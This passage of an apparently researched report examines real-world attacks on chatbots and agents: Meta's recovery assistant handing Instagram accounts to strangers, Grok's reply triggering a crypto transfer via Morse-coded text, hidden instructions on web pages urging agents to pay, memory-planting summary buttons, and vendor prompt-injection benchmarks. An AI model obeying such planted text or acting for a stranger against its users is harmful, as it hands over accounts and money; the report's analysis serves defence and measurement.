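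As a result, nobody can work out from these reports how many live chatbots are vulnerable. Suppose researchers test 200 chatbots, break into 10 and publish only those 10 cases. The public would see the same 10 reports if the researchers had tested only 12, but the share of vulnerable chatbots would be 83 percent instead of 5 percent. The test of twelve assistants is useful partly because it reports every result, including those for the eight assistants that read the hidden instruction and didn't obey it.

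Lack of access also limits what outsiders can find. Positive Security considered the flaw it found easy to discover, but only someone with an account at that business bank could have looked for it. Criminals can also open accounts and, unlike the researchers, are willing to send suspicious transfers.

Bounty programmes could supply some of the missing numbers without naming anyone, because they record how many researchers signed up to attack a given chatbot, how long they spent and how many reports the company accepted. If 300 people had tried to break a bank's assistant for six months and found two minor flaws, customers would have a better basis for deciding whether to trust it than a single write-up of a successful attack.

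## Incidents in which attackers gained something

In 2026, attackers used Meta's support chatbot to take over thousands of Instagram accounts, and one person got cryptocurrency worth about $174,000 out of a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot. In both cases, software that could act on requests accepted one from someone who had no right to make it.

### Meta's account recovery chatbot

In March 2026, Meta introduced an AI support assistant that it said could "resolve account issues from start to finish", including resetting passwords, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. The assistant took over routine account recovery from human staff.

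KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a security news site, describes a video of the attack that hackers posted on the messaging service Telegram. The attacker made his connection appear to come from near the owner's home town, asked for a password reset and chose to chat with the assistant. He then asked it to link the account to his own email address. The assistant sent a code to that address, and the code let him set a new password without access to the owner's email. Hackers may exaggerate their abilities, but TechCrunch journalists confirmed that the inbox in the video had received the code, according to eWeek's *Meta AI Support Exploit Hijacks Obama White House Instagram Account*.

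The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) put the total number of people affected at 20,225. In its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta explains that it counted users who had no two-factor login (a second login check), whose password someone had reset through the tool, and whose account an outsider had probably entered. The total is an upper limit because some of those people may have been owners recovering their own accounts.

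The Star's *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (2026) reports a larger figure, from internal Meta documents seen by the New York Times. About 34,000 accounts were affected, and attackers got into 20,000 of them. Two-factor login may have kept them out of the other 14,000. Attackers could request a password reset even for accounts that had it, according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers*, but a new password alone wouldn't have let them in.

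The attack probably did not bypass two-factor login, although The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reported at the time that it did so entirely. Meta's letter contradicts that report, and so did the hackers, who told their Telegram audience that the method failed on accounts with two-factor login. They had no obvious reason to understate what they could do.

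Many of the attackers wanted user names, because short names and common forenames are collectors' items. The Star reports that hackers took over and changed the user names of more than 3,500 accounts. The hackers claimed the stolen names were worth more than half a million dollars, but that is an asking price, and it is unclear how much anyone paid. Others wanted publicity and used the account of a senior US Space Force official to post pro-Iranian messages. Pro-Iranian images also appeared on the Obama White House account, though Meta disputes that hackers took it over by this method.

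The owners lost control of their accounts, and strangers may have read their private messages. The owners may also have lost control of any linked Facebook or Threads accounts, according to Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026). Neither of Meta's notices mentions stolen money.

Thieves have stolen user names for years, but they used to have to phish the owner, break into her email or bribe someone at a phone company to redirect her number. The Next Web points out that the chatbot made all this unnecessary. In Herley's terms, an attack that had taken real effort for each victim became scalable, because the same short request worked on any account that lacked a second login check.

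It is also unclear exactly when the takeovers stopped. Meta says it switched the tool off on 31 May, the day it discovered the problem. Two days later, hackers on Telegram claimed the method still worked, and more users reported losing their accounts, though some may only just have noticed an earlier theft. Victims told 404 Media, which first reported the attack in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, that they had no way to reach a human at Meta.

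### Prompt injection or a missing check

Commentators disagree about whether this attack was prompt injection. The Indian Express (2026) calls it that. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, thinks it hardly qualifies and blames Meta for connecting a chatbot to a process that could give away an account in one step.

In its letter to Nebraska, Meta says that the chatbot "functioned as intended" and that a bug in separate code failed to check whether the email address belonged to the account. If so, the same bug in an ordinary web form would have given attackers the same accounts without their having to fool a language model.

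Meta has an interest in this explanation. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* reports that the company paused only this recovery tool and kept its other AI support running. In its letter, Meta describes a reset link sent to the wrong address, while the hackers' video shows the assistant adding a new address and accepting a code in the chat. In both versions, nobody checked that the address belonged to the account's owner.

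Judged by which repair would have stopped the attack, the main fault was the missing ownership check. A working check would have prevented the takeovers even if the text fooled the model completely. A better model alone would not have been enough, because it can't determine who is typing from the request itself. The request was still adversarial text, since the attacker wrote it to make the system act against the account's owner, and the assistant became the attacker's confused deputy.

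Human staff might not have done better. The Next Web argues that a support agent would have verified the caller's identity, but Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told KrebsOnSecurity that criminals talk human agents into giving away accounts too. Such a mistake by a human agent usually gives away one account, though, while the fault in Meta's tool lasted about six weeks.

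### Account recovery at a bank

Goldin expects many more such attacks as large platforms let chatbots handle account recovery. This matters to banks because some of their chatbots can already change a customer's personal details. Capital One, for example, has said that its chatbot Eno can do this.

At a bank, a change of contact details could do more damage than it did at Instagram. Two-factor login protected Instagram users because the attackers changed only the email address. If a bank's chatbot could also change the phone number, a thief could receive both the second login code and the fraud alerts. The customer might then report the theft too late for the bank to recover the money.

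A thief can transfer a stolen user name within minutes, but a thief who got into a bank account would still face the obstacles to cashing out that Herley describes. The Meta case is therefore better evidence that strangers can get into accounts through a recovery chatbot than that they could take money from a bank account this way.

Ordinary software could send a confirmation to the old address or number before the chatbot changes anything. However, account recovery exists partly for customers who have lost their phone or can't open their email, and so can't confirm the change. A bank could ask those customers to visit a branch, or make them wait several days before they can use new contact details to authorise a payment. Both would bring back some of the delay that the chatbot was supposed to remove.

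### A gift to Grok's wallet

The Grok case involved two AI systems. Grok replies to people who tag it in posts on the social network X. Bankrbot, run by the company Bankr, carries out cryptocurrency transactions that users request in plain language. Bankr had automatically created a wallet for Grok's X account. Bankr's founder said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet and that Grok's account controlled it completely, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. A post by Grok could therefore trigger a transaction from the wallet.

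In early May 2026, an X user asked Grok to decode a message in Morse code. Grok's public reply contained an instruction to Bankrbot, which then sent 3 billion tokens of DRB, a minor cryptocurrency, to an outsider's wallet. The attacker never needed the private key to Grok's wallet, the secret number that normally authorises a payment, according to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*.

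| | Grok | Bankrbot |
|---|---|---|
| Whose requests it answered | Any X user who tagged it | For this wallet, Grok's X account |
| Power over the tokens | None directly | Could transfer them |
| What it did | Decoded the message and posted the result | Treated the post as an order and paid |

At first, the wallet didn't have permission to make such a transfer. The attacker reportedly unlocked the transfer tools by sending the wallet an NFT (a unique item recorded on a blockchain) that granted membership in Bankr's club. If the reports are right, a stranger was able to expand what the wallet could do without asking anyone responsible for it.

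Grok did roughly what the user asked, and a decoded sentence is harmless in most settings. Attack of the Fanboy suggests that the Morse code got the request past filters that might have caught it in plain English. But even with much better filters, Grok would have been an unsafe way to control a wallet, because it writes public replies to strangers. The serious mistake was to treat those replies as instructions from the wallet's owner. As in the Meta incident, nobody checked who was making the request.

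Estimates of the loss range from $150,000 to $200,000. Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* puts the tokens' value at about $174,000 when they were transferred. The recipient sold them almost immediately. Bankr later said that about 80 percent of the funds had come back and the rest was in dispute. If that percentage refers to the value of the tokens, between $30,000 and $40,000 was still missing. No bank could cancel the transfer, so the recovery presumably depended on the recipient's cooperation.

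The blockchain record is good evidence that the tokens moved, but it doesn't show why. The reports rely mostly on posts on X to explain that, and the attacker's own account has disappeared. Grok's description of the event as prompt injection is weak evidence, because a language model may repeat what other people have posted. The statement by Bankr's founder is stronger evidence, since he had little reason to invent a flaw in his own product.

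It is harder to establish whose money it was. The wallet belonged to a chatbot's social media account, so the loss didn't fall on a customer who had trusted an assistant with her savings.

### The one-dollar car and the free programmer

In late 2023, a visitor to the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, told its ChatGPT-powered sales chatbot to agree with everything he said, then got it to promise him a $76,000 Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar, as Fast Company recounts. The story is still a standard example of a fooled chatbot, but Fast Company mentions no sale at that price. The chatbot could make an offer, but apparently it couldn't take payment or hand over a car, so the known damage to the dealer was embarrassment. Whether a company must honour what its chatbot promises is a legal question. Air Canada lost a case over it, though its chatbot had made an ordinary error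 and had not been fooled by hostile text.

According to Fast Company, Reddit users found ways past the limits on Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus in late 2025 and used the language model behind it for free. Amazon paid for the computing, though the article gives no figure.

Two similar stories from 2026 were probably false. In March, a viral post claimed that Pepper, the customer service chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle, could write software. Sally Evans, a Chipotle spokeswoman, replied that "the viral post was Photoshopped" and that Pepper doesn't use generative AI. Soon afterwards, posts claimed that McDonald's support chatbot was debugging code for customers who didn't want to pay for an AI subscription. A person familiar with the matter told Fast Company that McDonald's had investigated internally, found no evidence of this, and believed the screenshots were fake.

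The Chipotle denial is stronger, because Evans made it under her own name and included a claim others could check. The McDonald's denial comes from an unnamed source, and companies have an obvious reason to deny such stories. However, the posts all used the same image as proof, which is more consistent with a copied joke than with many customers finding the same weakness. Even if both stories had been true, the companies would have lost only some computing time.

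### What the incident registers count

No case above involved a patient being harmed or a bank customer losing money because adversarial text fooled a chatbot. Cloned shops are a separate danger to shoppers, because they are usually built to fool people rather than machines. Two public registers cover AI incidents, but neither can supply a reliable count of adversarial harm. The AI Incident Database groups news reports into numbered incidents, and a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, collects and classifies such reports automatically.

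Both registers miss cases that never become news. A bank that refunds a customer may record the loss as ordinary fraud, and a settlement may bar the customer from discussing it. A patient who takes a wrong dose never sees the hostile text, so she will probably blame the chatbot's ignorance or her own.

Even a large attack can remain hidden for weeks. According to the notice in Maine, the attack on Meta began on 17 April, 44 days before the company discovered it. Meta discovered it on the day instructions began to spread on Telegram, so quieter thieves might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Meta's spokesman at first declined to say how many accounts attackers had taken over. The public learned the number because the company had to notify state authorities of a data breach. A company does not have to give such notice when a single customer follows bad advice.

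The registers also contain entries in which nobody came to harm. Report 6852 in the AI Incident Database is Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026), a news article about the experiment with invented patients by Lee, Jun and colleagues. The article also wrongly reports that the dangerous advice persisted in over 80 percent of cases for all three models, when the figure for Claude 3 Haiku was 39 percent.

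*AI Prescription Refill Program Sparks Safety Concerns in Utah*, an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, classifies the launch of Doctronic's refill pilot as an "AI incident" and lists physical injury as the type of harm. But the entry describes only possible harm, and Utah reported no serious safety incident in its own update on the pilot. The monitor's separate category for hazards would have suited this case better. An AI system wrote the explanation for the label, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's contents as its official view.

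Adding the two registers together would count some events twice. The transfer from Grok's wallet appears in the AI Incident Database as *Incident 1556*, valued at $200,000, and in the OECD's monitor as *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), valued at $150,000 to $200,000. Counting incidents also ignores their size, so the incident involving 20,225 Meta accounts would count the same as one involving a single account.

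Overcounting doesn't make up for undercounting. Suppose *T* harmful cases occur in a year, someone recognises a share *p* of them as attacks, and a share *q* of those reaches the press. A register that also contains *F* mistaken entries then has

*Tpq* + *F*

entries in all. With invented figures of 1,000 cases, *p* = 20 percent, *q* = 10 percent and 20 mistaken entries, the register has 40 entries. Half of them are wrong, and it still misses 98 percent of the real cases. If journalists become more interested and *q* doubles, the total rises to 60 without a single extra attack.

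Banks could produce better figures from records they already keep. When they investigate a fraud that a customer has reported, they could note whether a chatbot had changed the customer's details or answered questions about the payment shortly beforehand. They would also have to save the context of each conversation so that investigators could tell attacks from ordinary errors.

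## Counts of hostile text and scam shops in the wild

Researchers can search emails and web pages for text addressed to AI assistants, or put thousands of shopping questions to chatbots and check where the links lead. These methods don't depend on victims coming forward, and the resulting counts help to estimate *e*, the share of conversations with hostile text in the context. The counts are much less useful for estimating harm, because researchers have rarely traced such text from a page to a person who lost money.

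### Requests behind summary buttons

Over 60 days, Microsoft researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts meant to plant praise for the company behind them in the assistant's memory (the post's summary says "over 50"). The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries, and one of the companies sold security products. The most aggressive prompts were written to make the assistant remember whole passages of marketing copy.

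Free tools that add these buttons to websites probably explain why companies in unrelated industries used such similar wording. One supplier promises to help websites "build presence in AI memory". A marketing department could install the tool without thinking of it as an attack.

Microsoft demonstrated the trick with a made-up website, which then appeared among an assistant's saved memories. Its post doesn't report how many people clicked a real link, how many assistants saved the request or whether anyone got different advice afterwards. Its examples of serious harm, such as a business owner who puts the company's reserves into cryptocurrency, are hypothetical.

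The true number of companies is probably higher, because these buttons are on web pages and Microsoft counted only links that passed through email. The share of prompts that is malicious depends on the definition. The companies weren't scammers, but all 50 prompts count as adversarial text because they were written to bias an assistant that the user had only asked for a summary.

### Hidden instructions on public web pages

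In April 2026, Google published the results of a much larger search, which used Common Crawl, a public archive with monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. Google's researchers picked out pages containing phrases common in prompt injections. Google's Gemini model then classified each passage by its purpose and by whether it seemed out of place on the page, and people checked the results.

The later steps were necessary because most of the first matches were harmless, such as research papers and blog posts about prompt injection. Even a very accurate filter has this problem when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose 2,000 of 2 billion pages are hostile, and a filter catches 99 percent of them but wrongly flags one harmless page in 100,000. It then flags 1,980 hostile pages and about 20,000 harmless ones, so only 9 percent of its matches are real. (These numbers are invented.)

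Many of the genuine injections that Google found were pranks, such as a request to change the assistant's tone. Some website owners used injections to add context to AI summaries. Others used them to keep AI systems away, and one directed AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. Businesses also used hidden text to get assistants to recommend them over competitors. Google found only a few attempts to steal data, and these were crude. It also found commands meant to delete the files on a user's computer, but considered them unlikely to work.

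Google gives neither the number of injections nor the share that was malicious. Its only figure for the malicious category is a 32 percent rise between November 2025 and February 2026, which could mean an increase from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. The size of the archive may also have affected the figure, since a snapshot of 3 billion pages is 50 percent larger than one of 2 billion, and Google doesn't mention adjusting for this.

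The search also missed a lot. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and any page behind a login, and Google's list of phrases can't catch unusual wording. Payment references never appear on the public web at all, so only banks could count the hostile ones.

A study of job applications suggests that a search for familiar phrases can miss most hidden injections. Mohan Zhang and co-authors examined 196,682 real résumés and found hidden injections in about 1 percent of them, Search Engine Journal reports. More than 90 percent of these contained no explicit instruction, only hidden blocks of keywords meant to influence the model's judgement. Fewer than about 200 résumés, or at most about one in 1,000, therefore contained a hidden instruction. Job applicants have an unusually strong reason to try this, so the rate for product pages could be quite different. But if sellers also prefer hidden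 claims to hidden instructions, Google's method would miss most of what they write.

### Instructions to send money

Some hidden text on live pages is meant to trigger unauthorised transactions, according to *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Some pages were designed to make an agent start a payment, and others to send users to fraudulent payment links. One page used hidden text to promote a phishing site that imitated a well-known betting company.

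Unit 42 rates attacks by their authors' intentions, because defenders have little information about which ones succeed. It rates attempts at direct financial gain as "high" severity and attempts to destroy data as "critical". Google had found the same kind of destructive command and thought most people who wrote them were experimenting or playing pranks. An attack rated "critical" may therefore not work, and its author may not have expected it to.

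The two companies also searched different material. Google used a general archive of the web, while Unit 42 used data that Palo Alto Networks collects in its security business, which probably includes a larger share of malicious sites. This may partly explain why Unit 42 considers prompt injection "actively weaponized" and Google saw limited sophistication. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against these attacks and lists its products near the top of Unit 42's article.

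Unit 42's most detailed case is a scam page advertising "military glasses" at a fake discount. The page contained hidden instructions for AI systems that review advertisements, telling them to approve it so that the advertisement would reach ordinary shoppers, the intended victims. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this trick worked on a reviewing system in use.

Forcepoint, another security company, published ten examples of hidden instructions from live content in April, the same week as Google. PowerDMARC, which sells email security, reports that one was an instruction for agents with payment tools to send $5,000 through PayPal. A Forcepoint researcher described the instruction as ready for use rather than a test. PowerDMARC cites it as proof that criminals have used prompt injection "in real attacks", but mentions no completed payment.

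This instruction would work only if an agent with access to a funded PayPal account opened the page, followed the text and paid without asking its owner. Spending limits like the ones Walmart is planning would block a payment that large.

Google, Forcepoint and Unit 42 searched for hostile text but not for agents that had obeyed it, so their findings don't show how often it works. Laboratory rates are a poor substitute. Federico Torrielli and colleagues at the University of Turin hid instructions in 100 research papers, and Search Engine Journal reports that those asking for a positive review worked more than 98 percent of the time on ChatGPT and Gemini. By contrast, most assistants that read the earbud reviews didn't obey the hostile text in them. Researchers could get a more useful figure by giving current shopping agents test accounts, sending them to the pages Google found and counting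 the payments.

### Cloned shops in ChatGPT's answers

Scammers can also reach chatbot users without hidden instructions. In June 2026, the British scam-checking service Ask Silver reported that ChatGPT had linked to fake copies of the websites of two retailers, Russell & Bromley and Dunelm. According to Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results*, when Ask Silver asked for popular Russell & Bromley purses and bags, the answer included products, prices and source links, and some of these links led to the fake shops.

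Russell & Bromley was easy to imitate because it had gone into administration, a form of insolvency, in January. The clothing retailer Next absorbed it and its own website disappeared, but shoppers still searched for the brand, according to TechSpot's *PSA* (2026). The clone sites offered discounts of up to 80 percent, took orders they never delivered and stole payment details.

National Trading Standards, the UK consumer protection body, says in its press release *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers* that criminals are "poisoning" ChatGPT and other models. Anna Jones of Ask Silver was more cautious, telling the Guardian that the model "may have been" poisoned. The release cites a 2025 paper on planting malicious documents in training data. That paper may show such an attack is possible, but it isn't evidence that anyone used it to promote these shops.

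A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT found the fake shops by searching the web. It listed them as sources, which suggests it had retrieved the pages rather than learned about them in training. Infobae's *Los chatbots de IA recomendaron tiendas falsas en hasta 15%* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had removed two Russell & Bromley clones from its search index. If the model had learned to recommend the clones in training, removing them from the index wouldn't have stopped it from recommending them.

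Android Authority's *ChatGPT was caught recommending fake scam stores* says OpenAI took some of the sites down. OpenAI can remove a site from ChatGPT's search results, but that doesn't close the shop, and other chatbots and search engines may still link to it.

The press release also claims that the clones were getting hundreds of visitors a day through AI recommendations. It doesn't explain how anyone measured this, and outsiders usually can't see a website's visitor records. It also doesn't identify a customer who reached a clone through ChatGPT and lost money. Ask Silver's scam checker is free, but the company benefits from the publicity, and the release recommends its service for checking suspicious shops.

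The clones count as adversarial text only if their owners worded them to appear in AI answers, and it is unclear whether they did. False pages written for chatbots can fool them. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, describes a BBC journalist who got ChatGPT to tell other users that he was a champion hot dog eater.

### Shopping questions about 151 brands

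Ask Silver's examples show that chatbots can link to fake shops but not how often they do. Podqi, a US company, tried to measure this in September 2026 with Gauge, a company that analyses AI search results, and published its results in November. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity five questions about each of 151 brands, such as where to buy the brand and whether it had regional websites. unwire.hk's *AI 購物搜尋推薦假網店 研究發現有問題網站比例近一成* (2026) reports 2,265 answers per chatbot, which works out to three answers to each question about each brand.

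About 9 percent of the 6,795 answers included a "risky" site. Searchable, another company, had published a similar test of British retailers in July that used more than 72,000 questions.

| Share of answers with a problem | Perplexity | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podqi: a risky site | 15% | 8% | 4% |
| Searchable: a dead link, a copy or a different business | 10% | 4% | 5% |

Perplexity did worst in both tests, but ChatGPT and Gemini ranked in opposite order. The companies that ran the tests used different questions and definitions, so the results don't establish whether ChatGPT or Gemini is safer.

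Podqi defines "risky" broadly. The term covers sites that imitate a shop or sell counterfeits, and old brand addresses that someone else has registered. It also covers dead sites, because a scammer could buy their addresses later. Podqi checked 4,437 sites and classed 718 as risky, of which 351 were suspected fakes and 367 were dead. ID.nl's *Slecht winkeladvies door ChatGPT en Gemini* points out that a dead site is a nuisance but not necessarily a danger. Podqi also counted answers that mentioned a risky site only to warn about it.

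Of the answers that included a risky site, 57 percent presented it as a place to shop, 34 percent listed it without comment and 9 percent gave a warning. According to Clubic's *Chatbots IA*, ChatGPT gave a warning in 24 percent of its answers with a risky site, and Perplexity in 2 percent. Even a warning could be of little use. In one answer about Birkenstock, ChatGPT warned that online marketplaces were full of copies, then cited a dead site with the brand's name in its address.

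The question about regional websites had the worst results, with a risky site in 16 percent of answers. Chatbots suggested local sites for about 40 brands that have no local shop. A shopper who asks for a brand's French site may assume that one exists, and a chatbot that accepts that assumption may present someone else's site as official, even if nobody wrote text to fool it. When asked simply where to buy a brand, chatbots included risky sites in 6 percent of answers, and only one of those 82 answers included a warning.

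Answers about large brands included risky sites about half as often as answers about small ones. Infobae misreports this as about half the time. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT et Gemini peuvent vous diriger vers de faux sites marchands* also misreads a figure, attributing 24 percent of all warnings to ChatGPT. Based on the rounded figures, ChatGPT gave about 43 of roughly 55 warnings, or nearly 80 percent.

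Podqi has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells brands software that finds counterfeits and impersonators and automates action against them, according to Comcast's *Inside the AI Engine Taking on the Global Infringement Explosion*. One of the 151 brands, Madhappy, is a client. A broad definition of "risky" makes the problem look bigger, though Podqi published the number of dead sites separately.

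Podqi's choice of brands probably raised the rates too, because the list included streetwear labels that counterfeiters often copy. Podqi used an AI model to classify the sites and changed that model between its two rounds of testing. Some of the 351 suspected fakes may therefore be honest shops, and the classifier may have missed some convincing copies.

### From a bad link to a lost payment

By Podqi's figures, 9 percent of answers contained a risky site and 57 percent of those recommended it, so about 5 percent of all answers recommended a risky site. About half of the risky sites were suspected fake shops. If chatbots mentioned and recommended fake and dead sites equally often, roughly 2.5 percent of answers, or one in 40, recommended a suspected fake.

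Real shoppers may see fewer risky sites than Podqi's test found. The question about regional sites made up a fifth of the test, and without it the share of answers with a risky site falls from 9 to about 7 percent. Many shoppers ask about a type of product rather than a particular brand, and Podqi didn't test such questions. Neither Podqi nor Ask Silver measured how many people who see a bad link go on to click it, trust the site and pay.

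Bank customers face a similar risk if they ask a chatbot where to log in. Clubic cites a 2025 study by Netcraft, which tested 50 brands and found that a third of the login addresses a chatbot gave did not lead to the expected site. If nobody owns a wrong address, a criminal can register it and put up a copy of the bank's login page. The chatbot would then send customers to that page, even though the criminal had written nothing for it to read.

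Podqi didn't test an ordinary search engine, so its results can't show whether chatbots send shoppers to fake shops more often than a list of links would. But Perplexity did make one wrong page seem credible by calling it Stüssy's official site and the best place to start for guaranteed authentic items.

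## Tests of defences

Operators can't stop strangers from writing hostile text, but they can choose a model that follows less of it and limit the damage when a model does follow it. Developers now publish detailed figures on how well their models resist hostile text. There are fewer measurements of the safeguards that limit damage, which also slow down and inconvenience customers who aren't under attack.

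### What the newest models resist

Developers describe their tests of a new model in a document called a *system card*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model roughly matched or outperformed its predecessor, Opus 5, on every prompt injection test it covers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) simply describes the model as more resistant. The card also reports that, in some circumstances, Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions.

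Opus 5's results are a reasonable guide to what Opus 5.5 can withstand. Anthropic tested Opus 5 on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that collects attacks on AI agents. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) quotes the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

| Model | Attack succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
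| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |

With a single attempt, the rate was 0.2 percent for Opus 5 and 0.5 percent for Opus 4.8.

OpenAI has since replaced Sol as its leading model. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes the newer GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections", and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the figures. Some of the figures for Sol come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

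| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated attacker, typing as the user | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| OpenAI's automated attacker, hiding text in material the agent reads | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan's attacks, within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| A message board that urges the agent to misbehave | 52% | 0% |

The success rate of attacks on Sol ranges from 0.05 to 52 percent across tests, so a model's attack success rate means little without a description of the test. OpenAI built the message board to provoke bad behaviour and revised it repeatedly, which helps explain the 52 percent.

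Astra also improved much more against OpenAI's own attacks than against Gray Swan's. The success rate of hidden-text attacks by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, fell by a factor of 18, while the rate for Gray Swan's attacks fell by a factor of about three. OpenAI uses GPT-Red in training as well as in testing, so Astra may have learned to recognise GPT-Red's attacks better than hostile text in general. Gray Swan's result is therefore probably the better guide for a bank.

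The two Gray Swan results can't be used to compare Astra and Opus 5 directly. Sol scored 20.0 percent in Anthropic's version and 27.0 percent in OpenAI's, so the two companies must have tested under different conditions. If Astra's rate were lower in Anthropic's version by the same proportion as Sol's, it would be about 6 percent, three times Opus 5's rate. That is only a rough guess, partly because OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards switched on.

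OpenAI's version contained 1,810 attacks on agents that wrote code, used tools or operated a computer. The attackers wanted to steal or destroy data, compromise a system or make unauthorised transactions. Such a test is of some use to a bank, but it doesn't measure whether a false guideline would change a chatbot's advice about a drug. The test also uses planted instructions, but a seller may have more success with a false claim, like those in the experiment by Louck and colleagues.

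### Browsers, safeguards and cheaper models

A shopping agent that operates a web browser is more exposed to hostile text than one that receives a tidy product list. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that none of 200 attempts to fool the older Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface, as a person does with a screen and mouse, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time.

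Later models resisted attacks in browsers much better. In Anthropic's browser test of 129 scenarios, 50.7 percent of attack attempts succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5 percent against Opus 4.8 without extra safeguards, VentureBeat reports. Safeguards cut the rate for Opus 4.8 to 0.5 percent. The rate for Opus 5 was zero, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

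Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is a very good result, but the true rate could still be up to about 2.3 percent if the scenarios were a random sample of what an agent encounters. Anthropic also got this result in its own software. A shop that connects Opus 5 to its own browser agent may do worse if it leaves out comparable safeguards, which made a large difference for Opus 4.8.

Safeguards have been less effective in harder tests. Within 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface, attackers succeeded in 78.6 percent of cases without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

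Companies that answer millions of routine questions may prefer a cheaper model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that in coding and computer use, Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's leading models against attackers who adapted. But on Gray Swan's benchmark it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mostly when it operated a graphical interface. A shop could reasonably use such a model to answer questions about delivery times and a more resistant one to operate a checkout.

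### A low rate and many attempts

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports an attack success rate of 1 percent for an Anthropic model against an attacker who adapted and combined known techniques. The article treats this as a meaningful risk, and simple arithmetic shows why. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

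1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

Each attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all *k* fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. For *p* = 1 percent and *k* = 100, this is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 percent. At two cents per transfer, the amount in the bunq demonstration, 100 attempts would cost an attacker two euros.

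Real attempts aren't independent, though. The next table compares the formula's predictions with measured results. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
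| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

In every row, the formula predicts more successes than the testers found, probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack works one time in ten in one situation and never in nine others, for an average of 1 percent per attempt. After 100 attempts in each situation, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded in the weak one and failed in the rest. The average chance of success is then about 10 percent, not the 63 percent the formula predicts.

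Uneven rates always give a lower average than equal rates with the same mean, because the curve 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> flattens as *p* rises. But in the one weak situation, the operator's customers still face the full risk.

Attackers learn from failures, which makes their later attempts more likely to succeed, and defences tested against fixed attacks have generally done worse against attackers who adapt. But the operator can learn from failed attacks too, since a hundred unusual attempts to transfer money to one account may attract attention long before one succeeds.

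The formula matters most to an attacker with a single target, such as one rich customer. For a hostile product page that many assistants read, the expected number of successes is more useful, and it equals *p* times the number of readings. If *p* is 0.2 percent, the page will fool an average of 20 assistants in 10,000 readings, whether or not the attempts are independent.

### Limiting what a fooled model can do

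OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. An operator can prepare by assuming that some hostile text will fool its chatbot and working out what an attacker could then do.

The simplest defence is to put fewer untrusted fields in the context. When a customer asks for her balance, the software doesn't need to send the model any payment references. When she asks for recent transactions, ordinary software could display the references on her screen without passing them to the model. But the assistant then couldn't tell her which payment was for the plumber if only the reference mentions him. Leaving fields out lowers *e*, the share of conversations exposed to hostile text, and works equally well against attacks nobody has thought of yet.

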